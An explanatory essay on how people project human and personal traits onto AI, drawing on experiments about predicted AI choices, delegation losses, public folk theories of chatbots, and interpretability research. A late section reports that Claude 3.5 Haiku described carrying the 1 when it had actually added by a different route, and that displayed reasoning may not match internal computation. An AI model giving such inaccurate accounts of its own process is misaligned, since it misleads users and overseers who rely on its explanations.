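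But this is human projection. To show self-projection, Lee and colleagues would have had to find that students who recognised, say, Lincoln Center gave the robot a better chance of recognising it than other students did. They had the students' own answers but didn't report that comparison. If students had relied only on their own knowledge, the robot's origin wouldn't have mattered, but it did. Oddly, coming from New York lowered the robot's estimated knowledge of Hong Kong without raising its estimated knowledge of New York. The second experiment, with 48 students, had the same pattern. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether students thought that engineers had entered the landmarks into a database, that the robot had seen them, or that it had learned about them along with the language.

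The robot and trivia experiments disagree less than it first seems. In both, people rated the machine above a person overall. The correlations in the robot experiment concern which landmarks the robot would know. People can base their sense of which landmarks are obscure on what humans know and still believe that the robot knows far more than they do. The students in the robot experiment also had more reason to think about people, because they had watched a robot with a face hold a conversation in a human language, while the trivia players knew their counterpart only as an "AI system".

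Some evidence suggests that people project their own abilities onto AI. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Nathan Bos and others in which people based their first estimates of an image classifier's behaviour on their own abilities. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who get a question right think the AI is more likely to get it right than people who get it wrong do.

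### Guessing its choices

Questions about preferences have no right answer, so an AI can't simply be better at them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the economists Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia tested what people expect an AI to choose for a user. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices about tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They decided how much to bet, how much to give to a stranger, and how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 in 30 days. They also chose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In a guessing game, everyone named a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won.

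They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that the researchers had instructed to choose for a busy user. A prediction that was close enough earned a bonus. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants didn't know which model it was. These are seven of the nine problems:

| Problem | What people chose | What they predicted for the AI | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet out of 100 (35% chance to triple it) | 32 | 36 | 12 |
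| Bet out of 200 (50% chance of 2.5 times the bet) | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift out of 100, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number in the guessing game | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This is human projection, which the researchers measured as the share of the difference between the two averages that people predicted. For the gift out of 100, GPT-4o gave about 22 tokens more than people did, and people predicted that it would give about 4 more, or 20% of the difference. Across the nine problems, this share ranged from 8% to 20%. The 15% share for the bet out of 100 is too high because the formula ignores direction. People expected the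 AI to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet much less.

The size of the error also depends on the model. On the same problems, GPT-4o mini gave away an average of 31 tokens out of 100, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. People's prediction of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini. All of these models are now old, and the researchers had GPT-4o answer without first working through the problem. Newer systems may well choose differently, so the particular errors in the table are weak evidence about today's AI.

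The evidence for self-projection depends less on the model, because it comes from comparing people who were all predicting the same thing. In every problem, people who chose more themselves also predicted more for the AI. On average, someone who gave ten more tokens out of 100 than another person predicted about 3.5 more tokens for the AI, a slope of about 0.35. Across the problems, the slope ranged from 0.15, in the prisoner's dilemma, to 0.49. People's own choices accounted for between 8% and 25% of the variation in their predictions, so most of the variation had other sources.

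Participants had just made these choices themselves and may have repeated them as predictions to save effort. He, Shorrer and Xia therefore included a problem that nobody had faced before, a gift out of 200. People who had been generous in the other gift problems predicted that the AI would be generous here too. Their bets were much less closely related to this prediction, which suggests that they were projecting generosity in particular. Still, someone who remembers giving away half of 100 can easily write down half of 200, and everyone had chosen for themselves before predicting. A stronger test would have a group make only predictions, then give its own choices a week later.

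### Like me, or like people who are like me?

In September 2025, the economists repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted what other people would choose. The slopes were similar, between 0.22 and 0.59. On average, the slope for AI was 87% of the slope for people. Unlike in the trivia experiment, people seem to have projected themselves onto the AI almost as much as onto each other.

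Some people answer carelessly, which makes the link between choices and predictions look weaker than it is. For the bets and most of the gifts, the researchers corrected for this by using each person's answers to related problems, since people are unlikely to repeat a careless slip. The slopes rose to between 0.41 and 0.55 for AI and between 0.40 and 0.69 for people, so carelessness doesn't explain why the slopes for AI and people look alike.

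But this similarity is also consistent with the earlier explanation that a generous person thinks most people are generous and expects the AI to follow the majority. The second experiment can't rule this out, because it used different participants. We know how people's own choices relate to their predictions for AI and to their predictions for humans, but we don't know whether their predictions for humans fully explain their predictions for AI.

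Either way, people who differ expect different things of the same system. That meets the definition of self-projection used here, and the consequences are the same for anyone who lets the AI choose. How people reached their prediction matters more when deciding how to correct the error. Telling a generous person that most people give away about a quarter should change her prediction for the AI if she based it on people in general, but should have much less effect if she assumed the AI would do as she does.

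Using your own preferences as a first guess can be as reasonable with an AI as it is with a stranger. But the AI in this experiment knew nothing about the participant, so it would have made the same choice for a stingy person as for a generous one. Kevin He suggests in Penn Today that how companies market and design AI products may also encourage the mistake, though the experiment can't show what caused it.

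### Does experience help?

More experience with AI doesn't seem to have reduced projection. People who said they used generative AI at least two days a week had a projection slope only 0.06 lower than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The true reduction is unlikely to be much larger than 0.16, compared with a typical slope of about 0.4. Paying subscribers projected as much as everyone else, and people who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude projected slightly more than people who hadn't. Frequent users and paying subscribers didn't predict GPT-4o's choices any more accurately than others did.

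Participants who copied text from the experiment's web page were among the better predictors, with errors about 15% smaller. Some of them may have been asking a chatbot, which is a sensible way to predict what an AI would choose, though the researchers didn't intend it.

These measures of experience are rough, since people reported their own use and few can have had more than two years of practice by January 2025. But ordinary use may not teach people much about how a chatbot's choices compare with their own. Someone who asks for a recipe or a summary rarely learns how much of her money the chatbot would give away. If it does choose something for her, she may never work out what she would have chosen herself.

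### A formula for two mistakes

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* combines the two kinds of projection in one formula. Let *x* be the choice a user would ideally make, *m* the average of everyone's ideal choices, and *b* the AI's bias, meaning the difference between what it chooses and *m*. The AI actually chooses *m* + *b*. The user expects it to choose

*ρx* + (1 − *ρ*)*m* + *rb*.

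The number *r* is how much of the AI's bias a user foresees, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The number *ρ* (rho) is how much she projects herself onto the AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A user with accurate beliefs has *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. Human projection lowers *r*, and self-projection raises *ρ*.

In the gift problem, *m* was about 27 tokens and *b* about 22, and the estimates were roughly *r* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.35. With these values, someone who would give 50 tokens should expect the AI to give about 39, and someone who would give nothing should expect about 22. Both guesses are well below the 49 that GPT-4o gave, but the generous person's is closer because GPT-4o happened to give a lot too.

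If people only mixed what they would do with what the AI really does, without considering the average person, *r* and *ρ* in the formula would add up to 1. In the experiment they added up to between 0.28 and 0.60, so the economists rejected this simpler account. People's predictions leaned towards the average human choice as well as their own.

### Handing over the wrong decisions

These mistakes become harmful when people let an AI act for them. Suppose the translator is thinking of letting an AI agent decide how much the business should give to each charity that writes to it. The right amount depends on the charity, and she would have to read its accounts to work it out. She would like to give each charity £100 more than the average person would. The AI ignores her preferences. For half the letters, it gives £200 more than the average person would, and for the other half, £200 less.

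Amounts are in hundreds of pounds, and the loss is the square of the miss, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. Her type, or how far her ideal is from the average person's, is 1. The AI's bias is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so its mean is zero and its mean square is 4. She foresees half the bias (*r* = 0.5) and projects half her own type onto the AI (*ρ* = 0.5).

| | When the AI gives too much | When the AI gives too little | Average loss |
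|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants | 1 | 1 | |
| What she expects from the AI | 1.5 | −0.5 | |
| Loss she expects | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| What the AI actually gives | 2 | −2 | |
| Loss she suffers | 1 | 9 | 5 |

(All amounts are relative to what the average person would give.)

If dealing with the letters herself would be as bad for her as losing 3, she will hand them over, because she expects to lose only 1.25. She actually loses 5, so she would have been better off doing the work herself.

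When the bias averages zero, the loss she expects is *r*² times the mean square of the bias, plus (1 − *ρ*)² times the square of her type. Here that is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. The true loss is the mean square of the bias plus the square of her type, or 4 + 1 = 5. Both kinds of projection make people underestimate the loss, which pushes them towards delegating too much.

In this example, human projection causes the user's mistake. If she fully foresaw the AI's bias but still projected herself, she would expect a loss of 4.25 and keep the job. If she stopped projecting herself but still foresaw only half the bias, she would expect a loss of 2 and delegate the job. Self-projection does more harm when the AI suits the average person and the user is not average. For example, if the AI has no bias and the user's type is 2, her actual loss from delegating is 4, but with *ρ* = 0.5 she expects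 a loss of 1.

Surprisingly, people with more unusual preferences can end up better off as a result. Suppose the AI still has no bias, *ρ* is 0.5 and acting alone means a loss of 4. A user whose type is 3.9 expects to lose 3.8 by delegating, so she delegates, but she actually loses 15.2. A user whose type is 4.1 expects to lose 4.2 by delegating, so he acts alone and loses only 4.

### How a better AI can leave people worse off

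Improving the AI's alignment, meaning bringing its choices closer to what people want, can also hurt a user who underestimates its bias. Suppose her own preferences are exactly average, she still foresees half the bias, and acting alone gives her a loss of 3.

| Mean square of the AI's bias | Loss she expects from delegating | What she does | Loss she suffers | Loss with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
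| 16 | 4 | Acts alone | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | Delegates | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | Delegates | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Delegates | 2 | 2 |

When the AI is very biased, even someone who underestimates the bias can see that she shouldn't use it. When the mean square of the bias falls from 16 to 10, she starts using the AI and her loss rises from 3 to 10. Further improvements help her, but she does better than she did with the worst AI only once the mean square falls below 3. A less biased AI can make her worse off only if she changes which jobs she delegates.

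The calculation assumes that she never learns from the results. Someone who lost 10 on every letter might eventually notice if she checked. So the danger is greatest for choices that people seldom check or can't easily judge afterwards. The table is not an argument against making AI better aligned.

The economists measured predictions and didn't let anyone delegate, so this harm is theoretical. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that the more strongly people believed an AI would be right, the more likely they were to let it decide. This held for grammar, travel and questions about images, and most strongly for grammar. People also changed their beliefs in response to new evidence about the AI only about half as much as the rules of probability prescribe, so wrong first impressions would take a while to correct.

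In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people could delegate to an AI agent given their past choices or to one given their own description of what they wanted. 82% picked the agent they expected to match their choices at least as well as the other. Their expectations were often wrong, either about which agent was better or about how much better it was. Those who picked the agent with their past choices were right about it on average, but they greatly overestimated its advantage. Unlike GPT-4o in the token experiment, these agents had information about the person they were choosing for. Such personalisation helps the AI miss less of a user's preferences, but the user can still be wrong about how much it has picked up.

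### Why choices more than scores?

People may treat abilities and opinions differently even when they judge other people. In *Thinking One's Abilities Are Unique and One's Opinions Are Common*, Marks (1984) asked some college students to name their best ability and estimate how many of their peers were very good at it. Other students named an opinion that mattered to them and estimated how many of their peers would agree. Students thought their best ability was rarer, and their opinion more popular, than other students did when estimating the same items.

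People may believe that their talents are rare and that others agree with them because both beliefs are flattering. But that can't explain the trivia guesses, because expecting a machine to beat you by three points isn't flattering. Marks also asked about people's best ability, whereas the trivia players had to answer questions on whatever topics came up.

The AI's role may matter more. In the trivia experiment, the AI was another contestant, and people already thought computers were good with facts. In the token experiment, it was choosing for a user, and it's natural to imagine yourself as that user. People are also less sure how generous a machine is. They expected the AI to give away slightly more than they themselves did, though they might have expected it to give less if they had applied the common belief that AI relies on reason rather than feeling.

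The guessing game doesn't fit this division between ability and preference, however. Doing well in it takes reasoning. If everyone picks numbers at random, the average will be about 50 and the best answer is 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and so on down towards zero. GPT-4o's average answer was 24, while people's was 51, which suggests that many hadn't taken even the first step. Yet people projected their own answers onto the AI about as much as they did in the bets and gifts, with a slope of 0.40. Those who missed the reasoning apparently expected the AI to miss it too.

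Perhaps people expect an AI to answer as they would only when they are satisfied with their own answer. Someone who can't name the capital of Syria knows that she can't, so she has a reason to expect the AI to do better. Someone who gives away 27 tokens, or who picks 50 in the guessing game, sees nothing lacking in that choice and has no particular reason to expect a different one from the AI. If so, people should also project their quiz answers whenever they feel sure of them. A trivia player who confidently gives the wrong capital would expect the AI to give the same answer and would count both as correct. Kelly and colleagues asked only for scores, so their experiment couldn't have detected this.

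## Do people assume that AI uses methods they already know?

People tend to assume that AI uses methods they already know, but they mostly name methods that other machines use. In a survey of Americans, nearly half said that a chatbot answers a question by looking the answer up in a database. Evidence that people expect AI to use the same methods they use themselves is harder to find, and the most direct experiment on this can't separate a person's own methods from those that everybody uses.

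### What people say a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about AI, then weighted the answers to match the population. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, analyses their public data. Most people knew what chatbots are for (86% said that they write and answer questions with text), but were much less sure how chatbots do it.

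| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when someone asks a question? | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
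| | Passes on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how AI learned to write, which the post says was by reading text. But regular users knew no more than anyone else about what AI does with a question. Among regular users, 27% chose guessing words, which the post counts as correct, and 44% chose the database.

Since 39% got the first question right and only 28% the second, at least 11% knew that AI had learned from text but gave a wrong answer about what it does now. Perhaps they imagined that it had stored everything it read and looks up answers in those texts. One card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, corrects this idea, since the model doesn't keep the texts themselves.

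People who picture a database may expect a stored answer or none, and be unprepared for a fluent answer that is made up. The post suggests that this leads them to trust chatbots too much, but doesn't show whether the people who chose the database were also the ones who didn't know that chatbots make things up. The survey tested that knowledge by asking what a "hallucination" is, and 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Some of them may know that chatbots make things up but not know the word for it.

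Using AI doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They got 48% right on average, and daily users got 49%. Guessing on every item would score about 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents, so self-reported AI knowledge is a poor substitute for tested knowledge.

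It's also unclear how many people had a view about databases before the survey offered them one. The four shares for that question add up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as not knowing. By contrast, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that interviewees of all technical backgrounds often admitted they didn't clearly understand how chatbots remember things. One of them was an AI researcher who had never used the memory feature.

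In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults an open-ended question about which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) sorted the replies in *What do Americans think AI is?* About three in ten people named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 3% named search engines. People who didn't name search engines may still believe that ChatGPT works like one, because Pew asked what AI is, whereas Searchlight asked what it does. A person could easily answer "ChatGPT" to Pew's question and "looks it up" to Searchlight's.

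### How wrong is the database answer?

The database answer is right for some chatbots. Dewey, the parenting chatbot from the earlier experiment, works much like that. Other chatbots use prewritten scripts. A video shown to participants in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) explained that earlier chatbots followed strict hard-coded rules. The fifth of Americans who chose the script answer were roughly right about those older chatbots.

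Many current chatbots also search the web. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the language model from the product around it, which may include search, stored notes and other software. These additions can greatly affect performance. On one test of genetics questions, a language model that could query the databases of a US government biotechnology centre scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who assumed that the first system looks answers up in a database would be right about its most important feature.

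They would still be wrong to expect the exact answer from the database. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* warns that a model's writing does not always match what it finds on the web. A fairer survey question would specify the kind of chatbot. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PatchLens* when they tested a tool that lets non-experts look inside a language model. Their quiz specified a chatbot that can't search the web or use other lookup tools, so the database answer is plainly wrong.

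"Guessing the next words" is a better description of the model, but it leaves a lot out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces parts of the computation inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, the model first activated a representation of Dallas being in Texas, then combined it with one of Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas part with California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Retrieving a stored answer to the original question wouldn't produce that change.

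The researchers also had the model finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line, and the model then wrote the line to end on that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model produces its text one piece at a time, but the computation behind each piece can include intermediate steps and a plan for the end of the line.

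Lin regards "it just predicts the next word" as a folk theory in its own right. It is one of six, and each contains some truth:

| Folk theory | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It only predicts the next word | Developers first train models to do exactly that | Later training, search and other tools change what the system can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | It learns which continuations are likely | Different instructions and settings bring out less typical text |
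| It memorises and copies its training text | It can reproduce some passages, especially famous ones | Most of its output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the model itself | The product may store conversations and feed them back in |
| Safety training is a filter that someone could take off | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge |
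| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Being good at a task is different from having beliefs or wishes |

Lin adds that researchers and policymakers also hold folk theories. Some academic publishers, for example, warn authors that a language model may reproduce large chunks of other people's text. That can happen, but Lin thinks the warning encourages people to see the model as a lookup table and overlook the more common problem of uncredited paraphrase.

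Specialists wouldn't all choose the same survey answer either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) asked several of them. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that models which write out their reasoning perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described a model that had solved a famous mathematical problem as "reasoning like a human would". Kambhampati's answer is a little like the database option in Searchlight's survey, which didn't include Bubeck's answer.

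### Borrowed from people or from machines?

The survey can't measure how many people think a chatbot works like a person, because it had no option for someone who believes that the chatbot reads the question, thinks it over and decides what to say. The only answer involving a human was that a person in the background writes the replies, so the 6% is only the share who suspect this.

*Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, found that people in the United States and India lacked words for how chatbots process information, so they used words for what humans do, such as "thinking". They may have been projecting human thought onto chatbots, or it may have been just a way of talking. The industry supplies much of this vocabulary, so a user who tells an interviewer that a chatbot is thinking may only be repeating its makers'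 term. Quanta Magazine connects terms like "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" with a complaint from 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to colleagues who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone of that.

"Looking it up" is ambiguous in a different way, because people look things up too. A receptionist who answers callers' questions from a binder might imagine the chatbot doing the same. People seem more likely to be thinking of a search engine, though, and similar ideas are older than chatbots. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) mentions a 2008 study in which undergraduates saw the internet as a "huge information resource" and had no sense of the infrastructure behind it.

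A survey could separate the two explanations by also asking people how they answer questions at work. If receptionists with binders chose the database more often than those who answer from memory, that would suggest self-projection. If heavy users of search engines chose it more often regardless of how they worked, experience with search engines would be the better explanation. Searchlight's questions about chatbots don't allow this comparison.

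Some evidence suggests that what people know about computers affects how they explain an AI's behavior. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. People who had studied computer science or used language models a lot treated the nonsense as an error and carried on, while novices thought the machine had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny. This fits the prediction of Epley and his colleagues that people fall back on human explanations when they know little about something. But people who study computer science probably differ from novices in other ways, including how easily a computer unnerves them.

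### The idea that somebody programmed it

In *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* (December 2023), the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argued that the public also bases its picture of AI on ordinary software. On this view, people assume that a programmer wrote and understands the code for everything ChatGPT can do, or at least that an engineer could read the code and change one behaviour by editing the right line. As we saw, neither assumption is true of a language model.

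Ruthenis admitted to having no hard data, only an impression from conversations and from online discussions among people with no special interest in technology, where phrases like "it's been programmed to" are common. The Searchlight survey has since found that 33% thought programmers wrote rules and 23% thought people typed in answers, so 56% believed that humans had written the material directly. Older people were more likely to believe that programmers wrote rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to know that AI had learned from text.

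This supports the first half of the argument, that people think someone programmed AI, but it doesn't test the second half, that people think someone understands it. A person can know that ChatGPT learned from books and websites and still assume that OpenAI's engineers could explain any answer it gives. A survey would have to ask people whether they think the engineers could do that. The second half matters more to Ruthenis, who expected people to worry more about AI if they learned that nobody fully understands it.

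Several people who replied to the essay thought it overstated how detailed the public's beliefs about AI are. One had a relative who edits photos for a living, and whose customers often don't know what a file is, even after emailing her several. According to this commenter, such people see computers as magic and the person who repairs them as a wizard. Ruthenis answered that the argument doesn't require people to have any specific beliefs about AI. They know only that AI is software, so they assume that what they believe about software also applies to AI, including that people write it.

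A software developer then pointed out that programmers think of software as something that does exactly what they tell it to, whether or not they meant it, while users see something that mostly does what they expect and occasionally breaks for no reason. Another commenter said that Ruthenis had made the mistake the essay describes. If so, the essay is an example of social projection, in which someone who knows about computers assumes that everyone else thinks of them the same way.

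That would also make programmers the people most likely to hold the belief. Someone who has spent years writing instructions line by line can readily explain anything a computer does by assuming that somebody wrote the instructions for it. Applying that explanation to ChatGPT would be self-projection, since most people have never written a program. But the evidence is only anecdotal and doesn't quite fit. One commenter had friends with some knowledge of coding or engineering who often said that ChatGPT isn't really writing, just copying from a database or the internet. They were describing a method used by another machine rather than one from their own work. And if Rapp and his colleagues are right, people with a computing background are in some ways less easily misled. Nobody seems to have tested whether programmers are more likely to hold the belief than other people of the same age.

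Other replies accepted that the public was mistaken but objected to the words "no idea". One person wrote that we can't explain most medicines or plant varieties the way we can explain a bridge, but that it would be misleading to say we have no idea how they work. Another compared language models to the weather and to rocket exhaust, which engineers can predict or steer without following every detail. Developers can shape a model quite predictably through what they train it on; for example, the models that play chess well were all trained on a lot of chess.

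The word "programmed" is also partly right. Developers deliberately train chatbots to refuse certain requests, so someone who complains that a company programmed its chatbot to be prudish is right about who is responsible, even if nobody wrote code for that behavior.

### Reading an AI's explanation

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would. If the AI then gives an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given. The study inferred people's beliefs about the AI's process from their predictions. Surveys instead rely on people to describe a process in words, which many can't do.

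An image classifier, an AI that names what is in a picture, had labeled 89 photographs. Participants guessed which of two labels it had given each one. One label was correct and the other was a mistake the classifier had made or might easily have made. A group of 41 saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most influenced the AI.

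The people without maps expected the AI to choose the correct label 73% of the time. It had done so for only 30 of the 89 photographs (34%), because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. Yang and colleagues interpret the 73% as projection: people find these photographs easy and apparently expected them to be easy for the AI too. The high estimate could equally come from a general belief that computers are good at recognising pictures.

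The maps are more informative. They made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate on the photographs that the AI had got wrong, and slightly less accurate on the ones it had got right. The theory predicts how each map will change people's minds. It says that their belief in a label after seeing the map is proportional to

*P*(label) × e^(−*λ*(1 − *s*)).

*P*(label) is how strongly a person expected that label without the map. The similarity between the AI's map and the one they would draw to justify that label is *s*, which ranges from 0 to 1, and *λ* (lambda) sets how much a mismatch counts.

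In one trial, for example, the labels were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose that without a map people give toaster a 70% chance and quill 30%. The map then highlights a long thin shape, which has a similarity of 0.3 to what people would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to what they would mark for a quill. If *λ* is 4, toaster gets 0.7 × e^(−2.8), or about 0.04, and quill gets 0.3 × e^(−0.8), or about 0.13. Dividing each by their sum, the chance of toaster falls to 24% and the chance of quill rises to 76%. (The labels are real and the numbers are invented.)

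To measure similarity, the researchers had other participants outline the parts of each photograph that mattered for a label. The theory predicted quite well which photographs people would guess right about, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual accuracy, and did better than a version that ignored the maps. So people seem to interpret a saliency map roughly by considering what someone who saw a quill would have looked at.

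However, Yang and colleagues compared the AI's map with the average of people's outlines, so the theory never used the outline that a particular participant would have drawn. They also excluded people whose outlines differed too much from the average, reasoning that they probably weren't paying attention. In the group that outlined the correct labels, this removed 95 of 160 people. The method is reasonable for predicting what people in general will conclude, but it discards the individual differences that would reveal self-projection.

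Another problem is that the instructions differed between the two labels. For the correct label, participants outlined the object. For the wrong label, they marked the regions they believed "the robot attended to". Half of the comparison was therefore with people's idea of how a robot sees rather than how they would justify the label themselves. A cleaner test would have the same people outline the regions they would use to justify each label, then check whether someone who identifies a toaster by its slots interprets a highlighted slot differently from someone who identifies it by its lever.

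People seem to assume that an AI recognises a thing by looking at that thing, so an AI that had learned to recognise quills by the inkwells next to them would confuse people. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought highlighted regions had caused a model's decision when the model hadn't relied on them. They saw something similar in their own workshop, where thirteen philosophy graduate students explored the inside of a language model. The students were confused to find that it predicts a next word at every point in the prompt, not just at the end. People normally read a whole question before answering, so the students may have expected the model to do the same. They may also have got the idea from chatbots, which show a finished reply after a finished question.

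### Where people expect a machine to be different

Yang and colleagues suggest that people model an AI the way they model any other agent. Their experiment can't show this, because no participant predicted how another person would label the photographs. Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner compared beliefs about humans and algorithms in 2022, and found that people project their own understanding of how a decision is made more onto humans than onto algorithms. The trivia players showed much the same pattern with scores.

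People also expect AI to have a different style of thinking from humans. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, 101 people rated how far an AI and a typical person rely on rational arguments and on feelings, using separate nine-point scales. They rated the AI 5.8 points higher on rational arguments than on feelings, but rated the typical person 1.7 points higher on feelings.

In the bargaining game that followed, each player was offered ten cents out of a dollar and could either accept it or refuse and leave both sides with nothing. When players thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted it, compared with 37.5% when they thought it came from a human. The paper's explanation is that people become more calculating when they think the other side is calculating, though it also mentions others, such as that people may not expect an AI to be fair. Players described the other side's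 thinking only after deciding, so some may have adjusted the description to suit their decision.

The stereotype was also much weaker in the game, where players rated an AI that had just made them a stingy offer only 1.3 points higher on reason than on feeling. These were different people answering a slightly different question, but their ratings suggest that beliefs about AI in general may not carry over fully to a particular AI. The token experiment supports the same conclusion. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* suggests that people who see AI as a rational maximiser might expect it to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, yet participants in the token experiment expected it to cooperate almost as often as they themselves cooperated.

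These ratings are evidence against human projection, at least for how decisions are made. They are weaker evidence against self-projection, because the study asked about "a typical person" and not about the participants themselves. As the paper notes, people tend to think that their own decisions are more rational than other people's, so participants who rated AI as highly rational could still have been assuming that it decides the way they do.

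When people attribute "reason" to AI, we learn little about which methods they think it uses. A person can believe that AI is cold and logical and also that it does arithmetic the way children learn to at school.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most people learned to add 36 and 59 by adding the ones digits, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum without writing out any steps, they found two parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works out that the last digit must be 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and the model combines the two results to get 95.

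When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, a human method that it hadn't used. According to Anthropic, this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

Someone who assumes that the model carries the 1 is wrong about the process but will still predict the right answer. Even a mistake might not reveal the difference. In a simplified version of the two routes, if the estimate slips from 92 to 89, the nearest number ending in 5 becomes 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. A teacher who saw that answer would be quite sure that forgetting to carry had caused the error.

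The difference also shows up outside arithmetic problems. The part of the model that adds a 6 and a 9 also becomes active when it completes certain journal citations, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal began gives the year of publication. Someone who assumed the model adds in columns, as children are taught to, would have little reason to look there.

The example has limits. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old, small model, and Anthropic says that its method for tracing the model's computation captures only a fraction of it, even for short prompts. Newer systems can write out their working or pass the sum to a calculator, and may then use a method that people would recognise. But Quanta Magazine reports that the reasoning current models display doesn't necessarily match what happens inside them.

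The model's answer about carrying the 1 also makes projection harder to study. If the accountant asks the chatbot how it found the swapped digits, it may well mention that 270 is divisible by nine, because that is how people explain the trick. He would then be more confident that it works as he does, but this time the idea would have come from the chatbot. To find out what people project onto an AI, researchers need to ask them how they think it works before it gives them an explanation.

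## Does skill at a task help people judge AI at it?

Skill at a task helps people notice some of an AI's mistakes at it, but it can also lead them to dismiss good advice. It helps because people can check only the answers they could work out or test. If a chatbot records a prepaid insurance bill in the wrong year, an accountant will probably notice at once, but a translator couldn't tell that the entry was wrong.

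People still form opinions about AI answers they can't check, perhaps from how the answers sound. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that people take fluent language as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs. Language models are fluent on nearly every subject, including the ones they get wrong.

### Two systems that look the same

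Suppose the translator can check 60% of the answers she gets, and she is choosing between two AI systems.

| | Share of answers | System A is right | System B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers she can check | 60% | 99% | 99% |
| Answers she can't check | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| All answers | 100% | 95% | 81% |

B's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 55%, or about 81%. In 1,000 answers, A makes about 46 mistakes and B about 186, but she can find only six from each. The two look equally good to her, so she might as well choose the cheaper one.

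If she expects AI to struggle with the same questions she does, she will guess that both systems do somewhat worse on the questions she can't check. That makes her more cautious, but she still won't know that B is the one to be careful with. If the accountant can also check a typical half of the remaining answers, he will see A get about 97% right and B 88%. He will then know to choose A, although he will still overrate B.

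If each system were equally reliable on the questions she can check and the ones she can't, the answers she checked would be a fair sample of the rest, and being unable to check them all would do little harm. Because the systems' capability is uneven, she can't count on that.

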